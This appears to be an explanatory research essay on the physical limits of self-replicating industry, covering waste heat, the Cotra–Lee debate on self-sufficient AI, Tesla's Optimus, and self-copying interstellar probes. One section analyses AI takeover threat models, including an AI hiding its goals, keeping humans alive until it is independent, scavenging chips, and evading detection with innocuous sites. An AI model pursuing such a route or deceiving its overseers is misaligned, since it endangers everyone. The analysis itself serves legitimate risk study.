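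Waste heat ultimately limits growth on Earth, because machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add new heat that the planet has to radiate into space (DSHR's Blog, 2026). *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats computing as a growing source of this heat, strictly proportional to its scale and speed. That proportion holds only if chip efficiency stays the same, and more efficient chips would delay the problem.

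People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have a warming effect of roughly 3 watts per square metre, which energy use would match after between six and seven doublings. *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, an article on the trade website Energy Central, extends the present trend of tenfold growth per century and finds that in 400 years energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, with the surface as hot as boiling water. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take just over 13 years.

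Solar power adds much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But it needs land. Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's design would produce about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today.

An industry on the Moon or in orbit could grow without warming the Earth, but the yearly doubling would not apply to it. Binder's tables describe factories with access to rich ore, air, water and a century of infrastructure. Nobody has comparable figures for a factory that starts from lunar soil.

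## Running without human workers and suppliers

Forecasts of an industry that doubles every year assume machines that can already do every job. Today, people run the power stations, repair the machines and mine the ore. If they all stopped work, the AI systems that depend on them would stop too.

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. She counts the chips, power supply, factories and robots as part of the AI, which would have to keep copying itself without people until it reached hard physical limits. Being clever enough to do all the work is not enough. If people still built and maintained the power stations, an AI that could in principle replace them might not get enough robots into place before the electricity failed.

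The AI could make its first extra copies by compressing itself so that more fit on its existing chips. Cotra expects this to reach a limit. Robots would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. To keep growing for long, the AI would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry.

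### What would fail first

Electricity would fail first. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. Much of this is automatic, but people deal with the faults. Without them the grid would probably collapse within days, or a couple of weeks at most, though this is a guess because nobody has tested it. Gas-fired power stations need a steady flow of gas through pipelines, and coal-fired ones need people to keep the coal moving. Nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for more than a year, but they usually shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid.

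Data centres have backup batteries that last for minutes and backup diesel generators that typically have fuel for a few days. Cooling depends on the same electricity. If the cooling stops while the servers are running, a room packed with servers can overheat within minutes, and the servers then shut down automatically.

A data centre with its own solar panels could outlast the grid, but it would still need repairs. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times, about once every three hours. The training needed significant help from engineers only three times, because software restarted the work on other machines. But software cannot replace a broken machine, so without technicians the number of working machines would keep falling.

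Spare parts would run out next. Robots could extend the supply by taking fans, pumps and cables from idle machines, so a small data centre might keep running for years on parts from others nearby that had shut down. This would help less with large transformers, because each site has only a few. Electricity companies often wait two years or more for a new one, even when the factories are fully staffed.

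Chips last longer. The research group AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. This may understate how long they can physically run, because companies often retire working chips when better ones come out. Some GPUs reportedly last for decades.

Mines and refineries would stop on the first day, but for a long time this would matter least, because robots could melt down the enormous amounts of metal in existing cars, buildings and machines. Chip-making would run into shortages sooner, because it uses up very pure chemicals and gases that can't be salvaged from old machines.

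Without human workers, today's AI systems would fail within a few days because they have no robots to take over the work. Software that copies itself to other computers has the same problem, because it still runs on hardware that people make.

### Cotra and Lee on how soon this could change

Cotra debated this in the magazine *Asterisk* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

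They disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks that today's humanoids do little useful work mainly because of their poor brains rather than their bodies. If so, better AI could make the existing bodies useful, and AI is improving quickly. She also expects robots to develop as software did. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, and later a single kind of model learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at about the same time. She thinks general-purpose robots could learn mining, construction and maintenance in a similar way.

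Lee also thinks robot bodies are a serious problem. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers cannot train robots on what a hand feels because they lack the sensors to record it. She added that other sensors might make up for this, as laser scanners do for self-driving cars.

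Lee is even more concerned about wear. A human body can work for decades and heal from cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Once companies have a robot that matches a person, he expects them to take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to repair. He agrees with Cotra that production and cost often follow predictable trends once they start, but he doesn't think reliability does. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving cars could handle about 99 percent of situations, and it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

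Cotra describes the steps to self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it could produce something there, however slowly, without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. She thinks AI research could go through all three stages in about five years. The resulting AI would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Running the mines, power stations and chip plants would then mainly require making enough robots and putting the AI to work in enough places.

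Her own example of farming shows how large that last step is. Centuries of mechanisation have made farming enormously more productive, but it has not reached even adequacy. If nobody worked on farms, output would still fall by 100 percent because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle.

### Knowledge, money and the last 1 percent

Much of what chip-makers know is tacit knowledge, or skill they have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

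Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these jobs by then because doing so is profitable. An AI might also learn an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error. Lee's example is strong evidence that an AI would struggle if it suddenly lost its human experts, but weaker evidence if the AI had already worked beside them for ten years.

Lee is also less sure about the profit. Automating a chip plant would save the wages of thousands of people, but he doubts that the plant would run dramatically faster. Most of its routine tasks are probably automated already, and the remaining staff are there partly to fix the machines. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so anything that helps build more plants would be very valuable. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that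 the shortage is of experts rather than manual workers. Cotra thinks that once AI can do the work, regulation, company culture and physical bottlenecks will delay its adoption within the AI industry by a couple of years at most.

Collier asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where automation is less profitable. This seems to be the hardest question for Cotra. Lee expects companies to use simple, specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. A company gains little by removing that last worker, but self-sufficient AI needs all such workers to be replaceable. If the AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone or something at that mine has to do the final 1 percent. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will be able to do these leftover jobs without special training for each one.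 If she is wrong, industry could become very productive without ever becoming self-sufficient.

Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She imagines an intermediate stage at which about a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces do whatever the AI tells them. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. The number matters for safety because an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a few hundred people but would find it much harder to control millions.

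### What would change their minds

Cotra would look for steadily better robot hands, rising factory output of humanoids and robots that cope better with small changes around them. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in two or three years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would still allow for another route, in which a very intelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee admits that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

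She also wants someone to map every job involved in producing AI, from power stations to chip plants, and to track how many people each still needs. She would count progress made by specialised machines as well as by humanoids.

Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose quickly and they became cheaper and easier to repair. They would not need perfect hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced rapidly and companies still bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra's map is the better test, since humanoids might sell well and still leave many small jobs undone, but that test would be much harder to carry out.

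### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts argues that if an AI in a society like today's killed everyone at once and without warning, as some people fear, it would soon stop running, because no one would be left to operate the power grid or make its chips. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could do without them, which is similar to Potapov's argument about imports from Earth.

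AI Impacts argues that an AI that counted on learning the necessary skills afterwards would be staking its future on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have excellent hands but cannot make a chip. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force people to help, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

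One reader objected that the argument omits the AI's perspective and therefore obvious partial solutions such as scavenging. An AI as capable as a brilliant engineer could start with one solar-powered chip to run on and two crude robots to control. Each chip and solar panel the robots salvaged would support another copy of the AI, and each robot they built from old parts would add to the workforce. When one robot broke, another would repair it. The group would not need new chips for years, so it could rebuild industry slowly.

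An AI could also begin with a simpler chip industry than today's. Machines that draw circuits with an electron beam are slow, but much easier to build than those that use extreme ultraviolet light. An AI without competitors could fill warehouses with them to make up for the low speed, which no company could afford to do.

Home solar panels could supply enough power for one AI processor. A typical AI server uses about 1.25 kilowatts per processor. In a sunny place, a 400-watt panel averages about 80 watts over day and night, so one processor needs about 16 panels, plus batteries. Many houses have that many panels. Home systems usually switch off when the grid fails, but an electrician can rewire them, and the panels can last 30 years. It is less certain that such a capable AI could run on one processor, since today's leading models generally need several.

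The chips would also last a long time. Suppose the robots collect 100 million, and the AI needs at least 1 million to run its robots and rebuild industry. If every chip runs all the time and is equally likely to fail in any year, the stock shrinks as follows.

| Average life of a chip | Half the stock has failed after | Only 1 million remain after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4 years | 28 years |
| 12 years | 8 years | 55 years |
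| 30 years | 21 years | 138 years |

An AI could make them last much longer by running only a million at a time and keeping the others cool and dry, provided that storage did them little harm. The stock would probably be enough if rebuilding took a few decades, but the AI would have to ration it carefully if rebuilding took centuries.

The scavenging argument is therefore fairly convincing about chips and power, but less so about robots. Cheap robots without fingers have cooked meals and vacuumed floors while a person steered them, which supports Cotra's view that the brain is the main bottleneck. But the first two robots would have to open server racks, rewire solar panels and build more robots out of scrap, which is much harder.

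This also weakens AI Impacts' point about detection. An AI that planned to scavenge would not have to practise making chips while people were watching. It would need only a few sites with solar power, computers and good repair robots, and companies have innocent reasons to build those. AI Impacts' argument is strong against an AI that attacks today, but it will weaken as repair robots improve.

### What robots do unaided

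Robots already work alone for long periods in some factories. The Japanese company Fanuc has run a robot factory for up to 30 days at a time with nobody on the floor. People still supply the plant, maintain it and deal with problems.

*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a newer example in Munich, where Agile Robots uses production lines on which robots assemble other robots, including a humanoid called Agile ONE. The company aims to ship thousands of units in 2026. People still put together the hands and do the final assembly, and the lines start with parts from other companies.

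Mining companies have automated a lot of the driving. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks at its Australian iron mines for more than a decade, with supervisors in a control room in Perth about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still service the trucks on site. In modern chip plants, vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines, and technicians look after the machines. People in both industries are left with much the same work, and a self-sufficient AI would have to take over their repairs, delicate assembly and handling of anything unexpected.

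### Optimus in 2026

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is supposed to do jobs of this kind. At the beginning of 2026, workers were building each one by hand, according to Antena 3's *Secretul din spatele lui Optimus, robotul care ar putea schimba lumea*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The robots practised sorting Lego, folding laundry and using a drill. Engineers often controlled them remotely at public events, and some doubted they would be useful in factories.

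Output then grew roughly tenfold within months, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported in September. Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026), citing that report, puts output at a few dozen a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. At 300 a week, Tesla would make almost as many humanoids in a year as the world made in 2025. These figures come from people inside the programme. Tesla's quarterly report for investors gives no count, as Tesla Mag's *Optimus* points out.

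Workers still fit more than 100 small parts and screws into the hands and forearms of Tesla's Optimus robots. Some parts end up misaligned, and those robots have to come off the line for more work. The touch sensors have also been unreliable, so Tesla has designed a replaceable glove that contains them. An Optimus can do the tasks it has been trained for, but it struggles with slight changes, and even a fairly simple new task can take several days of training. Most of the robots are used for testing and collecting data, according to KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine*, and several of their components come from Chinese suppliers.

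ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that in October Tesla announced it had made its first robots to production standard, which it said proved that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was more cautious on the same day. According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026), Musk thought the hands, the AI and the robot's durability all still needed work. He said that the robot must not wear out after a month of use. If robots lasted only a month, their factories would have to replace the whole population 12 times a year just to keep it from shrinking.

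Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to improve the AI. The production line in Fremont, California, is meant to eventually make a million robots a year, and Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. In December, he told shareholders to expect a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

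The rise in production is some evidence for Cotra by Lee's test. But most of these robots have not yet been put to work, and their weak points are the ones Lee named: hands, durability and unfamiliar tasks.

### Musk's von Neumann machine

Musk has made much larger claims for the same robot. In February 2026 he said Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine, another name for a replicator. When the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase asked in June whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft, Musk answered that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first von Neumann probe, as The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) reports.

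SpaceX's planned satellite factories on the Moon would also use robots, though Musk did not tell investors which ones. Electromagnetic launchers would fire the finished satellites off the surface. Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026) describes a popular video of Optimus robots building a lunar base. A seller of Tesla accessories made the video, and the events in it have not happened.

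Tesla has not shown an Optimus assembling another Optimus. The Cornell machine of 2005 did build a copy of itself by stacking supplied cubes, although an Optimus is far more complicated. Solar panels could power a group of Optimus robots, but the robots would also need mines, refineries and factories to make their own parts. Tesla and SpaceX have started early construction of a chip plant in Texas, partly to supply Optimus, so robots on the Moon would still have to get their chips by rocket.

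## Probes that copy themselves from star to star

A probe at another star would have to make everything itself or carry a stock of parts that would eventually run out. A robot factory on the Moon could order its chips from Earth, but an order from another star would take years to reach Earth, and the delivery would take decades or longer.

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that civilisations might contact each other with automatic probes instead of radio signals. According to Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist Michael Arbib was the first to propose in the scientific literature that such probes could copy themselves. In 1974 he imagined machines that reproduced each time they travelled a fixed distance, so that they filled a growing sphere at a constant density. Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever discussed the probes now named after him.

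### Freitas's probe, step by step

Freitas published the first detailed design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He adapted Daedalus, a British plan for a robot spacecraft that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light years away. Freitas's probe has to stop to mine, so it needs fuel for braking and far more fuel to accelerate the braking fuel. It weighs 10.7 million tons at launch, about 95 percent of it helium-3 and deuterium for nuclear fusion.

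| Stage | Years | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 4 | The largest rocket stage burns out at 12 percent of the speed of light |
| Coasting | 43 | The probe travels to Barnard's star |
| Braking | 4 | The probe drops the empty stage, turns round and fires two smaller ones |
| Growth | 500 | A 443-ton seed lands on a moon and grows into a 346,000-ton factory |
| Copying | 500 | The factory builds and fuels a new probe |

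The probe goes into orbit around a moon of a Jupiter-like gas giant. Freitas assumes the moon is about 100 kilometres across and has the composition of an average asteroid. The seed lands with repair robots and a 412-megawatt power supply from the last rocket stage. Mining robots dig up ore, and crawlers haul it to refineries that extract the metals and most of the other elements. Other robots make alloys, shape parts and assemble them.

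The fuel comes from the planet's atmosphere, where balloon-borne plants separate out the helium-3 and deuterium, which tankers carry to the moon. Each plant lasts about 19 years, so the factory has to build 560 of them over five centuries to keep 21 running.

The seed could start on the new probe at once, but with so little equipment the job would take 390,000 years. Freitas has it build more equipment first, doubling the amount about every 52 years, which cuts the whole job to 1,000 years. If the factory grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it could then launch three probes every two years. He thought an ordinary factory might last 5,000 years with good maintenance and launch nine probes in that time.

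The seed carries six copies of the blueprint, and crawlers bury three of them on the far side of the moon in case of a disaster at the factory. Each copy holds about 9 trillion bits, or a little over a terabyte. Freitas allowed 54 tons for storing all six, though one copy would now fit on a memory card.

Much of the design relies on scaling up existing equipment, and Freitas assumed that ore processing would become ten times more efficient. He calculated that the factory would dig up about 61 billion tons of ore in 500 years, two-thirds of it to obtain molybdenum, a rare metal that Daedalus uses in its engines. To get this total, he added up the ore needed for each element. By the method that he and Zachary published a year later, the factory would need only the largest amount, the one for molybdenum. Freitas also noted that a probe made of more common elements might be at least ten times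 lighter or quicker to copy.

The plan for making computer chips is weaker. Freitas found that the equipment needed to make the factory's computers in time would outweigh the whole seed. In his design, some of the seed's general-purpose robots therefore build more of themselves for 267 years, then convert the whole group into chip-makers. Machines that shape metal are unlikely to convert so easily. He also estimated the mass of the chip-makers by counting a one-ton robot for each worker in a chip factory, which seems to leave out the machines the workers operate.

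Astronomers have found gas giants around only a minority of stars, whereas Freitas expected most single stars to have one. Barnard's star has four known planets, all smaller than Earth, so his probe could not refuel there. If one star in 20 has a suitable planet, a probe in the Sun's part of the galaxy would have to travel about 10 light years on average to reach the nearest one.

### Ageing in flight

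Marinko doubts that a probe would still work when it arrived. He finds almost no data on how well machines last beyond about 50 years. He gives the example of the Voyager spacecraft, which left Earth in 1977 and have kept working by using backup parts and switching off instruments. Some cathedral clocks are more than 600 years old, but people have kept repairing them.

Machines age even when they are switched off. Radiation knocks atoms out of place, which makes metals brittle, and it can turn some atoms into other elements. Metal under a steady load slowly stretches, a process called creep. Atoms also drift across solder joints and between the thin layers of a chip. Tin and zinc coatings grow fine metal hairs, called whiskers, which can cause short circuits and have disabled several communications satellites. In a vacuum, plastics lose some of their ingredients as gas.

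Cold would prevent much of this, because creep and the drift of atoms slow steeply as temperature falls. A process with a typical energy barrier of 0.7 electronvolts runs more than 10²³ times slower at −173°C than at 27°C. A probe could therefore coast for a very long time without its solder changing much. Radiation damage would still build up, and cold would make it worse, because displaced atoms need some warmth to return to their places. The probe might have to heat its parts from time to time.

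A probe's speed adds to the radiation it receives. At a tenth of the speed of light, each hydrogen nucleus in the thin gas between the stars hits the probe with about 4.7 million electronvolts of energy. A millimetre of aluminium would stop the nucleus, although dust would gradually wear the metal away. Freitas's probe has a 50-ton beryllium shield.

Backup parts work for short flights but not for long ones. Suppose a computer has an even chance of surviving each 50-year period. After 100 years, the chance that at least one of ten such computers still works is 94 percent. After 1,000 years, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of still working, so even 1,000 spares would almost certainly all have failed. On a flight that long, something has to repair the computers, and as Marinko points out, the repair equipment ages too.

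Marinko is thinking of voyages that last tens of thousands of years, whereas Freitas's flight to Barnard's star takes 51 years, about as long as the Voyagers have lasted. Ageing in flight is therefore a much stronger objection to slow probes than to his. However, Freitas's probe must start a fusion engine after decades of coasting, which the Voyagers have never had to do, and its machines must then work for another 1,000 years on the moon. His plan provides ten working repair robots during the flight and 7,700 at the factory.

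### The speed of the spread

Suppose a line of probes crosses a distance D in hops of length h at speed v, and stops for b years at each star to build a copy. The crossing takes

T = (D / h) × (h / v + b)

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. A probe flying at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to make a hop of 10 light years. If building a copy takes 500 years, each generation takes 600, and crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 generations, or 6 million years. But Freitas's factory needs 500 years to grow and another 500 to build the probe, which raises the total to 11 million years.

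| Hop, light years | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years to build a copy | Generations | Crossing time, million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 500 | 10,000 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 500 | 10,000 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

The probes spend most of their time building, so faster engines help little. Longer hops help much more because they require fewer stops. The astronomer Michael Hart made a similar estimate in 1975 for ships with people on board. Gizmodo reports that he calculated 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light without stops, and 2 million years if each colony had time to establish itself.

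Distance, rather than the number of probes, limits their spread. If each factory launched two, there could in principle be more than 100 billion probes after 37 generations, about one for every star in the galaxy. But after 37 hops of 10 light years, the probes would be at most 370 light years from home, in a region with fewer than a million stars. Long before then, only probes near the edge of the explored region could still find new stars.

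A line of probes can continue even if some of them fail. If each factory launches two probes and 60 percent of them build a new factory, the descendants of one factory have a 56 percent chance of continuing indefinitely, as long as there are free stars in range. At 50 percent or less, they are certain to die out. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, examines recent claims that all such lines must fail after some number of generations, which would keep the explored region small. Launching extra probes protects well against accidents, but not against a blueprint error that every descendant inherits.

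All the crossing times in the table are far shorter than the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. Even at a thousandth of the speed of light, the crossing would take only 105 million years. But each flight would then last 10,000 years, so Marinko's doubts about ageing would matter.

### Aiming at other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extend the idea to other galaxies, with far fewer hops. They would launch a separate probe from near the Sun to every reachable galaxy. The expansion of space puts the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach. On arrival, each probe would build a new launch site and send copies to all the stars in its galaxy. Probes would reach nearly every star in two or three generations, so copying errors would have few chances to accumulate.

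The launches need enormous amounts of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into mirrors around the Sun. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, use the power to mine and launch material for more collectors, and use the extra power to mine faster. If each cycle takes five years, dismantling the planet would take about 31 years.

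In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the machine that lands and copies itself weighs only 30 grams. They justify this by comparing it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They take 500 tons, roughly the mass of Freitas's seed, as the upper limit.

| Engine for braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Sun's output needed for all launches |
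|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5 | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8 | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With a 500-ton machine, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. That is still short by astronomical standards, so the argument does not depend on building a machine as light as an acorn. An acorn grows in soil, air and water, using chemistry that evolved on Earth, and nobody has a design for a 30-gram machine that can survive on an asteroid.

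The argument depends on assumptions about engines and dust, which Armstrong and Sandberg name as their weakest. They assume a fission rocket can use 90 percent of the energy in its uranium. At 50 percent, roughly what they think current reactor designs could reach, each probe would weigh about 3,400 tons instead of 35.

At 99 percent of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe survives anything smaller, and their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy so that one should arrive. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula would require hundreds of trillions of probes for the most distant galaxies.

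Armstrong and Sandberg leave out other ways to brake, such as a magnetic field that drags on the gas in the target galaxy, which could make the task easier. But even at half the speed of light, a flight to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take 5 million years. They expect that a probe that can stay inactive between stars could also do so between galaxies. This is a huge extrapolation from the Voyager probes' half-century in space, because radiation damage builds up even when a machine is inactive.

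### The missing probes

If probes can cross the galaxy in a few million years, and civilisations have existed for billions, probes should have reached the solar system by now. Hart argued from the absence of visitors that there are no other technological civilisations in the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler published a stronger version of this argument in 1980. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Ornstein (1982) explains that Tipler replaced Hart's human-like colonists with von Neumann machines, which are cheaper to send and less fragile. Tipler thought they would be so common that people could not have missed them.

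*Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler's later restatement, assumes that any intelligent species will expand beyond its planet and never stop. Critics have questioned that assumption from the start. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a sensible civilisation would refuse to build machines that might multiply until they had consumed the galaxy. According to Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), they also suggested that probes had avoided the solar system because intelligent life was evolving here, or that other machines hunted the probes.

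Restraint is a plausible reason for one civilisation not to build the machines, but not for all of them, because every group with the means in every civilisation would have to refuse. Armstrong and Sandberg list several groups that might build them: religious movements, people fleeing a government, and governments that want to reach other galaxies before anyone can flee there. Stopping all these groups would become harder as they gained access to more energy.

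A more promising reply is that the spread is slow or uneven. Newman and Sagan calculated in 1981 that colonising the galaxy could take between 50 million and a billion years. In 1998 the NASA scientist Geoffrey Landis proposed a model in which ships have a limited range and some colonies never send out any. If the stars form a cubic grid and each has six neighbours in range, the spread eventually stops when fewer than about 31 percent of colonies send out ships. Just above that level it continues forever but leaves large empty regions, one of which could contain the Sun.

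In later simulations that included the motion of the stars, empty regions could persist, partly because some planets are better places to live than others. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, replies that machines would be less particular than living settlers. He seems right about climate, but Freitas's probe needs a gas giant with a suitable moon, which might be rarer than a habitable planet. Landis's explanation has a more serious problem because it requires a colony to stay inactive for billions of years. A broken factory will stay inactive, but any other probe that arrives can start again at the same star.

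### Kipping's model of a filling universe

Kipping applies the argument to the whole universe. In his model, which he published as a preprint in June 2026, a galaxy can start a wave of machines that spreads in every direction and fills each galaxy it reaches. The model has three parameters: λ, the rate at which a galaxy starts waves; u, their speed; and the earliest time at which they can begin. The share of galaxies that waves have filled by now is

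f = 1 − exp[−λT − λn ∫ V(s) ds]

Here T is the time since waves could first begin, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and V(s) is the volume now covered by a wave that began at time s. The first term, λT, accounts for galaxies that start their own waves. The second adds up the waves that could have arrived from elsewhere. To find V(s), Kipping calculates how far the wave has travelled, allowing for the expansion of space, and takes the volume of a sphere with that radius.

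He bases his estimate of the earliest start on the Earth, which took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. If some planets formed very soon after the Big Bang, waves could begin about 4.5 billion years after it. If the first rocky planets were no older than the oldest that astronomers have found, the earliest start would be about 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang.

| Speed of the waves, as a share of light speed | Earliest start, billion years after the Big Bang | Share of galaxies that must start a wave to fill half the universe |
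|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1 in a million |
| Nearly 1 | 4.5 | 1 in a billion |

These shares are so small because each wave covers a vast region. In the middle row, the average wave has reached about 700,000 galaxies by now. If one galaxy in a million starts a wave, an average of 0.7 waves have reached each galaxy, and the chance that none has arrived is e^(−0.7), or about half. Ten times as many waves would fill 99.9 percent of the universe. So unless the starting rate falls within a fairly narrow range, the universe should be almost empty of such machines or almost full of them.

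The share of galaxies that would have to start a wave of probes to fill half the universe depends strongly on the wave's speed, because the volume of a wave grows with the cube of its radius. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the share is roughly one in a thousand.

Kipping also assumes that the waves never fail. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs 25 million years to reach us from Andromeda, about half a million times as long as the Voyagers have lasted. If probes could survive flights between stars but not between galaxies, the second term in the formula would disappear. One wave per million galaxies would then fill one galaxy in a million, and the argument would apply only to the Milky Way, as it did for Hart.

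### What our existence can show

Kipping assumes that galaxies filled with self-replicating machines contain no observers like us, because the machines have made them uninhabitable or otherwise kept such observers from arising. Under this assumption, our existence is evidence that the Milky Way has not been filled. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a case in which the assumption fails. An early civilisation might have sent quiet probes everywhere, programmed to stop other probes but leave living planets alone. People could then exist even if the Milky Way were full of machines.

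Even if observers like us can arise only in galaxies without self-replicating machines, our existence may be weak evidence that such machines are rare. If they had filled 99.9 percent of an infinite universe, infinitely many galaxies would still have none, and every observer like us would live in one of those. Kipping accepts that, on one common way of reasoning about such cases, we can therefore infer little from our existence about how full the universe is.

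Kipping also tries the self-indication assumption, a disputed philosophical rule that favours theories with more observers like us. In his model, the number of such observers is proportional to λ(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the universe that machines have filled. A higher λ means that more civilisations arise but leaves them fewer empty galaxies. The number of observers is greatest when machines have filled 63 percent of the universe. He argues that the rule gives some support to the idea that such waves exist.

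That calculation assumes a fixed ratio of waves to civilisations. But if nobody can build the machines, λ is zero however many civilisations there are. The universe could then be full of observers but contain no waves, and the rule would favour that case most. Kipping answers that such a crowded universe does not fit our failure to detect anyone. But astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky for signals, as he admits, and civilisations may be hard to detect or short-lived.

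### No builders, or no way to build

Let C be the average number of civilisations that have arisen per galaxy, and q the share of them that have started a successful wave of probes. The silence can at best set an upper limit on the product Cq. If Kipping's assumptions hold and Cq must be less than one in 100,000, there might be one civilisation per million galaxies, with all of them starting successful waves, or a thousand per galaxy, with fewer than one in 100 million doing so.

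No probes will arrive if there are no other civilisations, or if there are many but nobody can build the probes. Both explanations predict the absence of probes with certainty, so observing it cannot make one more likely relative to the other.

Specialists explain the lack of observed probes according to what they already believe about the engineering. Marinko suspects that replication is harder than the simple arithmetic implies. Ellery expects people to build self-replicating machines soon, and argues in *Self replicating probes in SETI* that any other technological species would do so too. He therefore thinks the lack of probes suggests that there are no such species.

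Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a technical limit, but object that it would have to apply to every species. That seems more a strength than a weakness, because metals creep and radiation damages crystals everywhere, whatever a civilisation wants. If fast, reliable probes are physically impossible, that would explain the silence without any agreement among civilisations. This argument doesn't show that they are impossible, and no known law of physics forbids them.

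Other evidence could distinguish between the explanations. A working replicator that started from raw rock would count heavily against the idea that nobody can build one, and would make the silence more surprising. If astronomers detected many civilisations but no probes, a lack of civilisations would poorly explain the absence of probes. The remaining possibilities would be that those civilisations could not build probes, chose not to, or hid them.

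### Looking for traces in the solar system

The lack of evidence for visiting probes also depends on how carefully people have looked. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), Freitas called it a sophism to infer from the absence of visitors that there are no other civilisations. In about 1980, he and the astronomer Francisco Valdes had begun a small search, photographing two points on the Moon's orbit, one ahead of the Moon and one behind it, where an object can stay for a long time with little fuel. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) adds that a probe in the solar system would most likely have come from within about 1,000 light years if it could not replicate itself, and probably from much further away if it could.

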